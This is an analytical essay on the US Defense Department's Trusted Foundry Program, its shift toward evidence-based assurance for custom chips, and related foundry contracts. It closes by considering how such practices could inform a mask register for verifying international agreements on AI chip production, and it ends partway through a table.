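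The Department of Defense (DoD) could not simply drop the program, because it estimated in 2017 that about 30 per cent of its major weapons programs relied on GlobalFoundries' trusted foundry. It also wanted more foundries. Merritt (2017), in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, reported that the DoD was working on technologies that would let any foundry make classified chips, and that it might be using several leading-edge plants by 2019, a forecast that proved far too optimistic.

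Lisa Porter, then a deputy under secretary of defense, made the fullest official case for the new approach in *The U.S. Defense Department's New Thinking on Microelectronics Security* (2019). She compared trusted foundries with an outdated way of protecting computer networks, in which companies built strong outer defences and trusted everyone inside, so an intruder who got in could do great damage. Under the newer "zero trust" approach, engineers assume that someone has already got in. Porter wanted the DoD to treat chip factories the same way and use data to decide how far to trust a chip. She also argued that a rule which ties the military to old technology does not make it secure, since moving from 130 to 10 nanometres improves performance five- to tenfold. But she accepted that trusted foundries met an important need for older chips.

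Two years later, Porter (2021) went further in *Witness Statement*, telling a House subcommittee that the pursuit of trusted foundries made the country more vulnerable. One of her examples was Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents. He held a security clearance, so his case is a fair warning about relying on clearances.

The comparison with networks is weaker for secrecy. A zero-trust network still checks each user's identity before granting access, and a clearance serves a similar purpose in a factory. Factory records might show that someone had altered a chip in time for the DoD to reject it, but if an engineer has copied the layout, the wafer records may look normal and the DoD can't get the secret back.

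### New laws and a missed deadline

Congress had already started to change what "trusted" meant. The program's 2004 definition was about confidence gained "by assessing the integrity of the people and processes" that produce a chip. Section 231 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2017 defined trust as confidence that chips "function as intended and are free of exploitable vulnerabilities". DoD officials compared the two definitions at an NDIA conference in 2017 and said they were causing confusion. If a spy copied the radar chip's layout without changing the chip, the chip would still meet the section 231 definition.

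Section 231 also required the DoD to produce a strategy and a directive on how its organisations could obtain trusted chips. Under the strategy officials presented to NDIA in 2018, DMEA would keep and expand its list of trusted suppliers while another program sought access to several advanced US foundries. The DoD was therefore planning to add a second way of obtaining trusted chips, even if some of its officials spoke of replacing the first.

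In Section 224 of *Public Law 116–92* (2019), Congress gave the DoD until 1 January 2021 to establish security standards for buying microelectronics. From 1 January 2023, every chip or related service that the DoD bought had to meet those standards, unless nothing suitable was available or the price was prohibitive. This requirement was much broader than Instruction 5200.44, which covers only custom chips for certain systems.

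The law required standards that dealt with where a company makes its chips, who owns it, who works there and who has access at each stage from design to distribution. It therefore did not favor production data over checks on staff. The standards could not be military specifications, and they had to suit commercial buyers and allied governments as far as practicable. The DoD also had to consult the insurance industry. Congress wanted suppliers to be able to make military and commercial chips on the same production lines.

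The DoD missed the 2021 deadline. Three months earlier, its Inspector General had announced an evaluation, which Stone's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition from a Trusted Foundry Model* (2020) described as a study of the move to a "Zero-Trust" model. The results came out in May 2022 under a title that referred instead to a "quantifiable assurance method". The full report, the Department of Defense OIG's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022), is controlled information, but a summary is public.

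The evaluators found that the DoD's research and engineering office had plans, money and laboratories for the new method but had not finished the rules. The office was still working on standards for custom chips, an update to Instruction 5200.44 and a separate new policy. Officials blamed the pandemic, staff turnover and a late start. They had begun the transition only in July 2020, seven months after the law passed and less than six months before the deadline.

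The office had also wanted the NSA to help lead the effort and analyse the threats, a central part of the work, but the NSA declined in April 2021 because it could not expand its capacity in time. The laboratories belonged to the Joint Federated Assurance Center, a DoD network that helps weapons programs check their hardware and software. They did not have enough capacity for every request, and the official in charge of microelectronics had no authority to decide which program came first.

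In July 2022, officials were still presenting their plans to a workshop at the American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary US standards (Rink and Lin, 2022, *Microelectronics Standards for DoD FY20 NDAA Section 224*). Seven months later, *Microelectronics Policy, Standards and Guidance* (Rink, 2023) showed the standards for custom and programmable chips as drafts and the one for off-the-shelf chips as only planned. The rule on purchases had taken effect five weeks earlier, so the law now required chips to meet standards that the DoD had not finished.

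Rink also quoted the office's leaders as saying there was "no known substitute" for the trusted foundry, and confirmed that custom chips still had to come from accredited suppliers.

### A GPS chip that no accredited foundry could make

One weapons program, Military GPS User Equipment, had run into the problem before the standards existed. Military GPS receivers use M-Code, an encrypted signal that is more powerful than older ones and helps users resist jamming and false signals. The program wanted a small, low-power receiver card with a new custom chip. Coleman reports in a 2023 review that no accredited foundry had the technology to make the chip, and neither did any foundry that complied with the ITAR export rules. The program and its suppliers considered other designs, other technologies and looser requirements, but none worked.

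Before asking companies for bids, the program's manager needed a clear way to get the chip made. The program requested relief from Instruction 5200.44, but the DoD's acquisition office refused. The program's staff then wrote an analysis of how they could protect the chip at a commercial foundry, and discussed it with Sandia, the DoD's research agency DARPA and others. The under secretary for acquisition approved this plan, and the DoD cited it as a pilot for other programs.

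The export rules still stood in the way. The program argued that ITAR should not apply to a chip that leaves the factory with no specifically military features, since users would load the sensitive part afterwards. DoD officials helped clarify the rules in 2019, and the State Department decided that the chips were not ITAR items as manufactured. The program asked for bids that December, after taking more than two years to get access to the technology.

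The GPS program protected its secrets mainly by keeping them out of the layout. A foundry employee who stole the layout would get the design of a GPS chip without its sensitive military functions, and an inspector who examined the masks wouldn't find those functions either. The program relied little on factory records for this, although more than 80 per cent of its protections matched the DoD's later draft requirements for the lowest level of quantifiable assurance.

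The case shows that officials could be persuaded to approve a commercial foundry. It offers no evidence yet about the chip itself, which the companies were still designing and checking in August 2023. Coleman is therefore premature in presenting the case as proof that commercial foundries can meet the DoD's requirements.

Even the design data was incomplete. The GPS program required its contractors to share all their design information with government laboratories. But chip designers license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other companies, much as programmers use software libraries, and some of those companies' licences and confidentiality agreements did not allow the blocks to be shared. The files therefore arrived without critical blocks, and reviewers could not fully rebuild the design to check it.

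### Three chips on commercial production lines

The DoD's main test of the new method was Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP), a project that Microsoft led. BAE Systems supplied two designs, a processor for use in space and a chip that mixes digital and analogue circuits. Raytheon supplied a digital transceiver chiplet, a small chip that engineers combine with others in one package. Intel made two of the three chips on its Intel 16 process, and GlobalFoundries made the other on its 12LP process.

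Design work began in November 2021, the teams sent their layouts to the foundries in December 2022, and the foundries finished the wafers in May 2023. The pilot tested a draft standard at its lowest level of assurance and left out packaging. The DoD asked for data that companies normally produce, including the output of their design software and records of how they had checked licensed blocks. It also asked the foundries for records of the wafers' production.

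Both design teams and both foundries delivered the data the DoD had requested. Coleman's panel confirmed that companies already collect all of it in the normal course of design and manufacturing, except the country of origin. That gap is awkward because manufacturing location is the first item on Congress's list for the standards. Still, the result supports Porter's claim that commercial quality records can serve a second purpose.

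The records were much harder to use than to collect. Employees compiled the data by hand, and each company used its own format. Some of the design software companies required confidentiality agreements before anyone could look at their programs' output. Under the licences for the ready-made blocks, the companies could release some data only to named individuals. The panel doubted that this process could work for many chips at once.

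The volume of data was also daunting. Reviewers mostly looked at one type of record at a time, although comparing several types would provide the most useful evidence. For example, they could compare the list of blocks in a design with the files showing who had checked each block, to find any that nobody had checked. Such comparisons were very difficult to do by hand. The panel suggested machine learning, and gave "reticle locations" as an example of data it could help analyse. A reticle is a mask, so this may mean records of where the masks were, but it could also mean the positions on the wafer where the machine printed each pattern.

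The pilot found inconsistencies, previously undetected vulnerabilities and gaps in the design data. However, the reviewers treated all threats as equally likely and harmful, perhaps partly because the NSA had refused to take on the threat analysis. They therefore had no good way to tell a serious warning from a trivial one. It was also unsettled what a program should do if a warning came weeks after a wafer had moved to the next stage. Scrapping the lot could delay a weapon, but using it would make the check pointless.

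Analysis of the factory data was still under way when the panel reported in August 2023. By then the pilot had shown that foundries would hand over production records for a few prototypes, but not that anyone could find tampering in them.

According to the panel's figures, DoD had the equivalent of fewer than four full-time staff on the pilot programs, most of them contractors. Breaking Defense (2023) highlighted the panel's warning that the shortage of resources and the lack of a roadmap were seriously holding back the work.

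### Looking for extra wafers in factory records

Coleman's panel lists several questions that production records could help answer. Did the foundry treat the military lot differently from others? Did the lot wait somewhere unexpectedly long, which might have given someone a chance to tamper with it? Did the foundry make more chips than the customer ordered?

The last of these matters for masks, because a mask doesn't show how often a foundry has used it. Suppose the foundry reports starting 28 wafers to fill the contractor's order for 25 wafers of radar chips. Each time a printing machine uses one of the 40 masks, the factory's software normally logs the wafer, the mask and the time. If the log shows 32 different wafers for one layer, the foundry started at least four that it did not report.

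An analyst would need to count wafers rather than exposures, because a wafer may legitimately appear twice in the log. When a pattern is misaligned, technicians can strip off the light-sensitive coating and print the layer again.

This check works best against a dishonest employee or careless record-keeping. A foundry that decided to cheat could run the extra wafers under another customer's name or delete them from the log. It would then have to make the altered log agree with its mask storage records, blank wafer purchases and machine hours. That would be difficult if an outsider could see all of these records, but fairly easy if the foundry chose which ones to send. The panel acknowledged that quantifiable assurance depends on foundries being willing to provide data. It described the overproduction check but reported no results from one.

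### What the Air Force review concluded

When a congressional committee asked for the review in July 2022, it already considered quantifiable assurance more viable in the long run than dedicated trusted foundries. A letter from the DoD to the Inspector General worried the committee. In it, the DoD said it could not plan a transition until the new method had proved at least as protective as the old one. The committee thought this test might be impossible to meet because it is so hard to prove that any security method works.

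The committee's argument had merit, because nobody had ever tested the trusted foundry that way. The DoD's caution was more reasonable for classified designs, where a single leak cannot be undone.

Coleman, the Air Force's chief scientist, drew the panel's 27 members from government, defence contractors, chip companies and universities. They included staff from Intel, Qualcomm, the NSA and Sandia. Microsoft and Raytheon, which had both worked on the pilots, each had an employee on the panel. No member came from DMEA or a mask company, although DMEA's director briefed the panel. The panel presented its findings as a consensus.

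The panel contrasted the trusted foundry, which relies on trust in people, with quantifiable assurance, which relies on trust in data. A clearance gives the DoD a reason to believe that an employee won't leak a design, but the program relies on good commercial practice to keep the chip free of tampering and does not verify that it does. As the panel put it, one can reasonably assume that cleared staff have not sabotaged the process, but can't prove it. Data can provide evidence about the chip itself, but it can't satisfy a law that bars foreign citizens or people without clearances from seeing a design.

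Older plants with little automation produce few useful records, so the DoD has to depend on their staff. In the most advanced plants, machines do most of the handling and log nearly everything. The panel thought that imposing the old human controls there would cost a lot and add little.

The panel also objected to the name "quantifiable assurance". Nobody can calculate a meaningful probability that a chip contains no hidden circuit, because an attacker may have used a method no one has thought of. Reviewers can only judge whether the evidence is good enough for the chip's intended use. DoD policy now uses the term "evidence-based assurance".

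The panel concluded that the DoD needed both methods. It recommended that foundries offer optional sets of controls on top of their normal process. One set would use data to check integrity, another would meet the export rules, and a third would protect classified work. A classified radar chip could use the first and third together.

Estimates of the cost of adding controls for classified work ranged from $200 million to $5 billion, and the panel found none of them credible without further analysis. The higher estimates may have assumed separate production lines, which the panel considered unnecessary. The DoD therefore could not tell whether clearing an advanced foundry would be affordable, even though the expense was one of the main arguments against doing so.

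### Why masks came out as low risk

The panel rated the risk at ten stages in the life of a custom chip by combining the likelihood of an attack with the harm it would do. The panel wrote "program" where the likelihood depended mainly on decisions by the weapons program.

| Stage | Risk of alteration | Risk of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | Program | Program |
| Design | High | Program |
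| Checking the design | Medium to high | Program |
| Mask fabrication | Medium to low | Low |
| Wafer fabrication | Medium to low | Low |
| Packaging | High | Medium to high |
| Testing finished chips | High | Medium to high |
| Configuration and programming | High | Program |
| Integration into the weapon | Program | Program |
| Operation and maintenance | Program | Program |

The panel thought an altered mask could do as much harm as an altered design, but that an attacker was much less likely to succeed at altering a mask. It therefore wanted new spending to go to design, packaging, testing and programming, and wrote that stronger security for mask and wafer fabrication should not be the priority.

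Good commercial practice explains much of the low rating. Advanced foundries guard their customers' designs closely, and the panel thought an attacker would find almost anything else an easier target. Mask shops also inspect their masks. NDIA's working group had similarly judged in 2017 that someone who altered a finished mask would probably need help to get it past inspection.

The DoD's own controls are a less likely explanation, because the review concentrated on digital chips at the most advanced nodes, below about 12 nanometres, where DMEA had not accredited any foundry. Any protection there came mostly from the companies. Removing existing protections could still raise the risk, because the panel based its ratings on "currently available mitigations". The review's focus also means that the ratings may not apply to older plants and the mask shops that serve them, which do much of the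 program's work.

The ratings depend heavily on what counts as part of the mask step. The table has no separate row for mask data preparation, which the Defense Science Board had considered one of a saboteur's best opportunities. A mask made from an altered file would still pass inspection. NDIA's group noted that foundries replace worn masks, so an attacker could have several chances to slip such a file into mask production.

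The panel also rated the harm from a leak as only medium at the mask stage but high during design, without explaining the difference. One plate reveals only one layer, but the mask shop's files contain the shapes for the whole chip.

The scope of the panel's review matters most for a mask register. The panel considered enemies who might steal or alter a chip against the wishes of both the customer and the foundry. In that case the mask shop has a commercial interest in protecting the customer, and its inspectors help do so. The panel did not consider a mask shop that deliberately makes an extra set of plates for a willing customer and leaves it out of the records, so the panel's low rating is not evidence that this would be difficult.

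### The accredited suppliers' reply

Accredited suppliers could object that the panel described the program too narrowly. The Defense Microelectronics Activity accredits companies for design, packaging and testing as well as fabrication, and the panel saw some of the greatest risks in those three other stages. By NDIA's count, only 16 of the 83 accredited sites in September 2023 were foundries. In its direct comparison, however, the panel wrote that the trusted foundry covers only fabrication, and elsewhere it defined the program as a service that GlobalFoundries offers. On another page, the panel acknowledged that trusted flows protect sensitive information during design and packaging.

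The panel also wrongly stated that the trusted foundry originated from the 2014 sale of IBM's chip business to GlobalFoundries. By then the program was about ten years old and had expanded well beyond a single foundry.

These mistakes weaken the panel's case for spending less on trusted suppliers. Breaking Defense reported that the panel wanted less investment in the trusted foundry because the foundry protects the least risky stages. That argument is fair for the foundry contract with GlobalFoundries, but not for an accredited packaging company or test house. The panel's detailed recommendations were milder, calling for continued use of the trusted foundry and adequate funding for DMEA.

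In October 2023, two months after the review, an alliance of 12 accredited companies told an NDIA conference that the program was the current standard for confidentiality. They argued that it prevents tampering before and during fabrication, and that custody records help show that a chip is genuine. Their briefing mentions logs of materials and staff, and "line-of-sight monitoring", which suggests that someone watches sensitive items as they move. At an NDIA conference a year later, the alliance repeated the claim that accreditation assures integrity.

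The companies have a commercial interest in the program and offered no test results to support the claim about integrity. Custody records can show who had access to a wafer but not whether a cleared engineer altered the circuit, which was the panel's main criticism.

Glum has a stronger practical argument. DMEA checks suppliers before production starts, so a weapons program doesn't have to wait for experts to review each finished chip, which he warns could delay programs by years. The GPS program had already lost two years before it could ask for bids, although that delay came from a lack of accredited foundries and from the approval process, not from a review of finished chips.

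By 2023 the two sides disagreed less than they appeared to. GlobalFoundries had made prototypes for the pilots, and the suppliers' briefing lists "Quantifiably Assured Manufacturing" among the benefits of the trusted foundry. Glum wants DMEA to accredit advanced commercial plants with a "light touch" that uses their automation. On 31 March 2023 DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process, which narrowed the gap that had started the dispute. DMEA had no plan to accredit anything more advanced.

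Heidi Shyu, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the review would inform the DoD's evolving standards, according to Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023). The panel had proposed that a new board, with members from government, industry and universities, write those standards and that DMEA do the accrediting, including for the data checks.

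## 2023–2026: what the program covers and requires now

The DoD kept the program despite the dispute over production data. In the most recent published count, from September 2023, DMEA had accredited 83 sites, 16 of them foundries. Sites join and leave, so buyers need to check the current list, which DMEA links to from its website. The National Academies reported in 2024 that many of the accredited foundries were sole-source suppliers. If one small foundry left the program, its departure could therefore leave some weapons without an accredited source, much as the sale of IBM's plants threatened to do for weapons that needed leading-edge chips.

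The most advanced accredited process on public record is GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre line at Malta, New York, which DMEA added in March 2023. The National Academies described access to the line so far as "quite limited", so a contractor could not count on using it. onsemi's East Fishkill plant gained accreditation in October 2024, but this did not extend the program to chips with finer features.

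Some foundries still want to join. NCMS's *Optimization of Microelectronics for Improved Maintenance and Sustainment*, a project announcement from a US manufacturing research consortium, describes work to secure a foundry for radiation-hardened chips. The project team will decide which departments, staff and processes to assess, then look for the least intrusive way to secure them. The first goal is to comply with the rules for exports and sensitive unclassified information. The foundry could later build on that work to seek full trusted status.

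### The third GlobalFoundries contract

IBM's second ten-year contract, which GlobalFoundries took over in 2015, was due to end in the mid-2020s. DMEA sought ten years of uninterrupted access to "measurably secure, State-of-the-Art semiconductor foundry services" in a March notice for the successor contract (SAM Daily, 2023). GlobalFoundries won the contract, although it had stopped developing processes below 12 nanometres five years earlier. Glum defines state of the art as 7 nanometres or less, so by that definition the DoD was asking for more advanced chips than GlobalFoundries could make.

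The Defense Microelectronics Activity puts the contract at $3.13 billion, with fixed prices and a ten-year ordering period. It is an "indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity" contract, which means the two sides agree on terms in advance and the government places orders as needed. The $3.13 billion is therefore a ceiling, and the government may spend much less. GlobalFoundries probably bears more of the risk of low orders than IBM did under its take-or-pay contract.

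The contract lets the contractor with the radar chip order small runs from a plant that would otherwise have little reason to accept them. The contractor can order prototypes and then production volumes through TAPO, according to DMEA's *Foundry Production Runs*. A GlobalFoundries executive quoted in I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* called this "front-door access" to advanced technology.

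The same executive mentioned the company's commercial and ITAR flows as well as the trusted one, so some of the $3.13 billion may pay for chips made outside the trusted flow. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much accredited work the DoD buys.

In an earlier notice, *Trusted Foundry Access III Manufacturing*, DMEA wanted the supplier to do all the work in its own facilities. GlobalFoundries could hardly have met that condition for masks, since it had sold mask-making equipment from its Vermont plant in 2019. Either the condition did not cover masks or the final contract relaxed it.

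A separate agreement with IBM covers the "manufacturing security" part of the program. In November 2023, DMEA (2023) announced that it intended to renew this agreement without competition, with a ceiling of $576 million over ten years. The unnamed US chip manufacturer where IBM is accredited for security services is therefore most likely GlobalFoundries.

If the DoD spent both contracts to their limits, IBM's security work would take about 16 per cent of the total. That is the closest thing to a public price for securing the trusted foundry, but it is rough because orders may fall well short of either ceiling and GlobalFoundries presumably includes some of its own security costs in its wafer prices.

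### The rule of 2024 and the choice of 2025

In February 2024 the Department of Defense replaced the 2012 version of Instruction 5200.44. The new version still requires programs to buy custom chips for covered systems from accredited suppliers, but it adds a procedure for exceptions. If no trusted supplier is available, the head of the military department or defence agency that needs the chip must approve the purchase. For an Air Force radar, this would be the Secretary of the Air Force.

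Before approving an exception, the component head must consider how the program will manage the risk. The instruction lists engineering measures that reduce weak points, hardware tests, checks for counterfeits, and intelligence about the supplier. The military GPS program had to take its case to the under secretary for acquisition, but a similar program now has a written procedure and an approver within its own department.

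The 2024 text also widened the rule in places. It names nuclear weapons, missile defence and protected satellite communications among the systems that Defense Department components can bring under the rule, and it explicitly includes spare and replacement parts for critical components. A contractor that reorders a radar chip 20 years after the original purchase therefore can't assume that the reorder is exempt.

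DMEA's web page on the program still quotes the older rule, without the exception. The page uses the name Department of War, so it was written or updated in late 2025 or later. A contractor relying on it would think the requirement is stricter than it is.

The Department of Defense issued the second instruction, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (5200.50), in June 2025. It carries out section 231 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2017, which became law eight and a half years earlier, in December 2016. It covers microelectronics in general, while the purchasing rule in 5200.44 concerns custom chips.

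Two neighbouring paragraphs of the 2025 instruction are hard to reconcile. The first requires DoD components to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers "when available and in accordance with DoDI 5200.44". The second requires them to meet their microelectronics needs by one or more of three routes, "as appropriate". They can use accredited suppliers, evidence-based assurance (formerly quantifiable assurance), or another risk-based method that the component head has approved.

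The more convincing reading is that programs can choose among the three routes for microelectronics generally, but custom chips remain under the older rule. A looser reading would let programs choose any route for any chip, making accredited suppliers optional, but then the paragraph on custom chips, which refers back to 5200.44, would have no purpose. Under the stricter reading, a program that wanted to rely on factory data for a custom chip would still need its component head's approval, and could ask for it only when no accredited supplier was available.

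Neither instruction defines "available", which leaves room for disagreement about when an exception applies. Suppose the radar's designers want a 5-nanometre chip. No accredited foundry is known to offer one, so the radar program could claim an exception. But an official could reply that a 12-nanometre chip would be good enough and that an accredited foundry makes those. They could also disagree about whether an accredited foundry with no free capacity for 18 months is available. Since the radar program writes the chip's specifications, it has considerable influence over whether a supplier counts as available.

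The duty therefore remains strong for older technology, where programs can choose among accredited foundries. For the most advanced chips, it now amounts to a duty to request an exception from the component head. The DoD does not appear to publish how many exceptions component heads have granted or refused, so outsiders can't tell how often programs request them.

The 2025 instruction also changes the role of accreditation, making it part of the evidence for trusting a chip but not enough on its own. It lists buying from an accredited supplier as one of five factors in evidence-based assurance. The others are test results, the chip's security features, precautions against counterfeits, and the management of circuit blocks licensed from other companies.

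The instruction uses the section 231 definition of trust, which does not cover leaked designs, but separate rules protect classified information whichever route a program takes.

Programs that chose evidence-based assurance in 2025 had little detailed guidance to follow. Jamison (2026), in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*, reports that the NSA published a catalogue of threats to custom chips and best practices for the first level of assurance. The NSA released them in August 2026, fourteen months after the instruction. The catalogue could help with a problem from the earlier pilot projects, in which reviewers treated every threat as equally likely and harmful. But the best practices are advice, and it is unclear whether the DoD regards them as the security standards that Congress wanted by January 2021.

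### The National Academies' criticism

In the same 2024 report, the National Academies argued that the program had limited the DoD's choice of partners. The most advanced chip companies use plants that are not accredited, so the DoD loses contact with current manufacturing methods and with the circuit blocks that designers license for them. The National Academies thought that while foreign companies led the industry, the DoD could not have a chip that was both "trusted" in the traditional sense and the most advanced.

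The committee wanted the DoD to speed up evidence-based assurance and review the policies that kept the department out of commercial plants. Once the new system was in place, program managers could order advanced chips without further review. The committee accepted that this would mean giving up some traditional security controls and taking on more risk to information. The 2025 instruction goes only part of the way, because exceptions for custom chips still go to the head of a DoD component.

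The committee was right that the accredited foundries lag far behind, but it exaggerated the gap in one example. It wrote that if the DoD had tried to build its own AI chips around 2018, it would have had to use a 90-nanometre process, the program's most advanced at the time. But DMEA's 2016 list already included a 32-nanometre process, though that would still have been a poor basis for an AI supercomputer.

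Accreditation is only part of what keeps the DoD from using advanced plants. The committee wrote that the department would struggle to design competitive chips at the newest nodes even if a modern factory made them for free. Its orders would also still be tiny, even without the accreditation requirement.

Defenders of the program, such as the Potomac Institute (2024), reply that domestic fabrication alone won't keep out defects, malicious code or hidden additions to a circuit. This is a sound argument against treating location as proof of safety, but it does not show that accreditation keeps these things out.

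Their other main argument concerns old parts. Chesebrough told a conference in 2022 that trusted suppliers keep chips available well after commercial companies would drop them. The National Academies did not really contest this, since their criticism was mainly about new chips. Weapons already in service need older chips, so for them it matters much less that the accredited foundries are behind the leading edge. In the summary of their report, the National Academies described the trusted foundry and quantifiable assurance as two approaches to working with commercial suppliers, and found that the DoD needed something more comprehensive.

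### Intel, TSMC and Samsung

When the committee was writing, the United States had none of the world's production capacity below 10 nanometres, according to a 2022 estimate. Intel was preparing its new 18A process, and the foreign chip makers TSMC and Samsung were building plants in Arizona and Texas. By late 2026 Intel was increasing production on 18A, so the DoD had a domestic source of chips far more advanced than 12 nanometres. The DoD has dealt with that source through subsidies and contracts, and there is no public sign that DMEA has accredited it.

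The first of these arrangements, RAMP-C, ran from 2021 to July 2026. It developed Intel's process and the design tools outside customers would need. Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* explains that the government covered companies' costs for running test chips before the tools were finished, a risk the companies would not normally take. The participants included Nvidia, Microsoft, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. Intel learned how future customers judged the process, and defence contractors got early prototypes.

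Its successor, Secure Enclave, funds production. Intel (2024) announced that it would receive up to $3 billion in direct funding to expand "trusted manufacturing" for the government. The money comes from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip plants in the United States. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) describes the aim as a production capability that meets military needs for advanced chips. The award became final in November 2024, alongside a separate $7.86 billion for Intel's commercial plants.

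Intel repeatedly uses the word "trusted" in its July 2026 announcement about the end of RAMP-C, but does not mention DMEA accreditation. The company may mean only that it protects the government's designs. A factory can take subsidies and make military chips securely even if DMEA has not examined its custody plan. The Secure Enclave terms that would show what Intel must do are not public.

Using Intel's plants also brings back the risk of depending on one company. Intel's foundry business lost $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and took in only $293 million from outside customers. GlobalFoundries was in a similar position when it took over the DoD's contract.

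TSMC and Samsung also face the limits on foreign ownership that GlobalFoundries overcame with a US subsidiary. They could perhaps do the same, but neither appears to have announced an accreditation for its American plants. The CHIPS Act helped bring both companies' projects to the United States, but subsidizing a factory does not determine who may see a customer's layout.

DMEA is preparing to buy from foundries it has not accredited. Its new scheme, Rapid Assured Access, will let weapons programs and their contractors order from several US foundries on terms negotiated by TAPO. Jamison (2026), in *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*, reports that the winning companies will share a ceiling of $500 million. Each must run a working foundry in the continental United States. DMEA can add more companies later.

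In an earlier notice, *Rapid Assured Access (R2A)* (2026), DMEA asked foundries whether they could offer a trusted flow at an accredited site, up to Secret level, or comply with ITAR, but said neither was required. It also asked which country and state their masks came from, and whether they could get them in the United States if they did not already. It requested five years of domestic wafer shipments and a promise of 12 months' notice before a process ends, compared with the two years IBM had promised.

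The notice sets no ownership condition, so a foreign company's US plant could in principle take part. DMEA asked about processes as fine as 7 nanometres, though only as an example. The formal solicitation followed in June. DMEA amended it five times and moved the deadline to 6 August, and does not appear to have announced any winners since.

These contracts would fit the 2025 instruction, which lets the DoD's acquisition office provide access through either accredited suppliers or long-term contracts that DMEA runs. But 5200.44 doesn't exempt custom chips ordered this way. If the foundry isn't accredited, the program still seems to need approval from its component head. A ready-made contract could save months of negotiation, and that approval could then be the slowest step.

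| Arrangement | Company | What it provides | DMEA accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | GlobalFoundries, onsemi and others | Trusted status for named services; no promise of orders | Yes |
| Third ten-year contract | GlobalFoundries | Orders up to $3.13 billion | Held for the trusted flow |
| RAMP-C | Intel | Money for design tools and test chips, 2021–2026 | None announced |
| Secure Enclave | Intel | Up to $3 billion to expand secure production | None announced |
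| Rapid Assured Access | US foundries, not yet named | Orders up to $500 million in total | Not required by the March 2026 notice |

### Share of purchases, cost and known breaches

The most quoted figure on the program's use, which the National Academies took from a 2021 news article, is that 2 per cent of the DoD's chips come from trusted suppliers. Most of the department's chips are ordinary commercial parts that the rule never covered, so the low figure does not show that the program failed. In 2014 the DoD estimated that custom chips made up less than 2 per cent of those it acquired. The two figures could mean that nearly every custom chip came from an accredited supplier, but they are too rough and too far apart in time to prove it. A count of chips also does not measure how important each one was. The accredited suppliers' share of custom chips would be more useful, but the DoD does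 not appear to publish it.

The contract ceilings cap some of the spending, but there seems to be no public figure for how much more a customer pays for the trusted flow than for the same wafers made commercially. DMEA has its own small chip plant in California, which makes parts that commercial companies have abandoned. An audit by the DoD's Inspector General found that DMEA spent $32.4 million to maintain the plant between January 2014 and July 2019 and used it for five batches of wafers, or about $6.5 million a batch. The National Academies thought the money might be well spent if it kept an important older weapon working.

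The main public case of delay is still the GPS program, which waited more than two years for access to a commercial foundry. One case can't show what is typical, particularly as the GPS program began before the 2024 procedure for exceptions. DMEA does not appear to publish how long accreditation takes on average or how long customers wait for trusted wafers.

There also seems to be no public record of security breaches at accredited sites, missing masks or wafers, or suppliers that lost their accreditation for poor security. Glum knew of no malicious part from an accredited supplier, but designs could still have been stolen, and the DoD might never discover such a theft.

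## What the program offers a mask register under an AI agreement

Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, so several researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or monitor their production. A mask register could help enforce such an agreement. Mask shops in the member countries would report the masks they made, chip plants would report the masks they held, and international inspectors would compare the two. A mask missing from the register could be a sign that a plant was making an undeclared AI chip. If inspectors also had the plant's printing records, they could look for undeclared runs of a declared chip.

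### Existing proposals start at the wafer

No published proposal appears to include a mask register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and ways to verify them. Seven would keep a registry of where AI chips are, six would track chip production, and three would send inspectors into chip plants. The comparison sorts the proposed measures into 34 categories, none of which concerns masks.

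*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that inspectors monitor production lines and follow each processed wafer through cutting and packaging. If a wafer went missing, its last holder would be responsible. Each finished chip would have a unique number, and a directory would list its owner. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) also begins with fabrication. It covers logic and memory chips, testing, packaging and assembly, and would halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. It also mentions "key inputs to chip production", which could include masks, but leaves the details to a future annex.

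*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chip plants report their volumes, specifications and sales, and undergo regular and surprise audits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would track each advanced chip from fabrication to destruction, and rates it as feasible in the near term.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) propose something closer to a mask register in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Key firms in the chip supply chain would have to register their production facilities and document every transfer of components. Inspectors would look for unauthorised production, evaluate chip designs, and check a few randomly chosen chips against those designs. Mask shops could fit into this scheme, but Scher and Thiergart leave the details of tracking chip production to future work.

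The nearest idea is in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which describes a small security processor that would accompany each AI chip and report or restrict what the chip does. To prevent anyone from making a doctored version of the processor, the paper suggests locking the manufacturing equipment to the approved design, so that a representative of an international body would have to authorise any change. A lithography machine prints whatever pattern is on the mask, so in practice the lock would have to control which masks go into the machine.

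None of these works appears to cite the Trusted Foundry Program, so using it as a precedent for a mask register is new, and much of the comparison rests on inference.

Starting at the wafer makes sense because so few plants make AI chips. The notes to an earlier version of the draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, estimate that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI logic chips, and that only two or three plants support the process used for most of them. If inspectors could watch those plants and count every finished AI chip, they might not need to track masks.

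But the same plants also make chips for phones. According to the notes, finished AI chips are easy to recognise by their large memory capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Counting the blank wafers that enter a plant doesn't show which will become AI chips. With mask records, inspectors could tell from the first printed layer, long before the chips were finished.

### Six needs of a mask register

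| Need | What the program offers |
|---|---|
| Every mask maker takes part | No: mask shops choose whether to join |
| Each plate belongs to a declared design | Partly: the supplier knows the design but does not declare it to an outside body |
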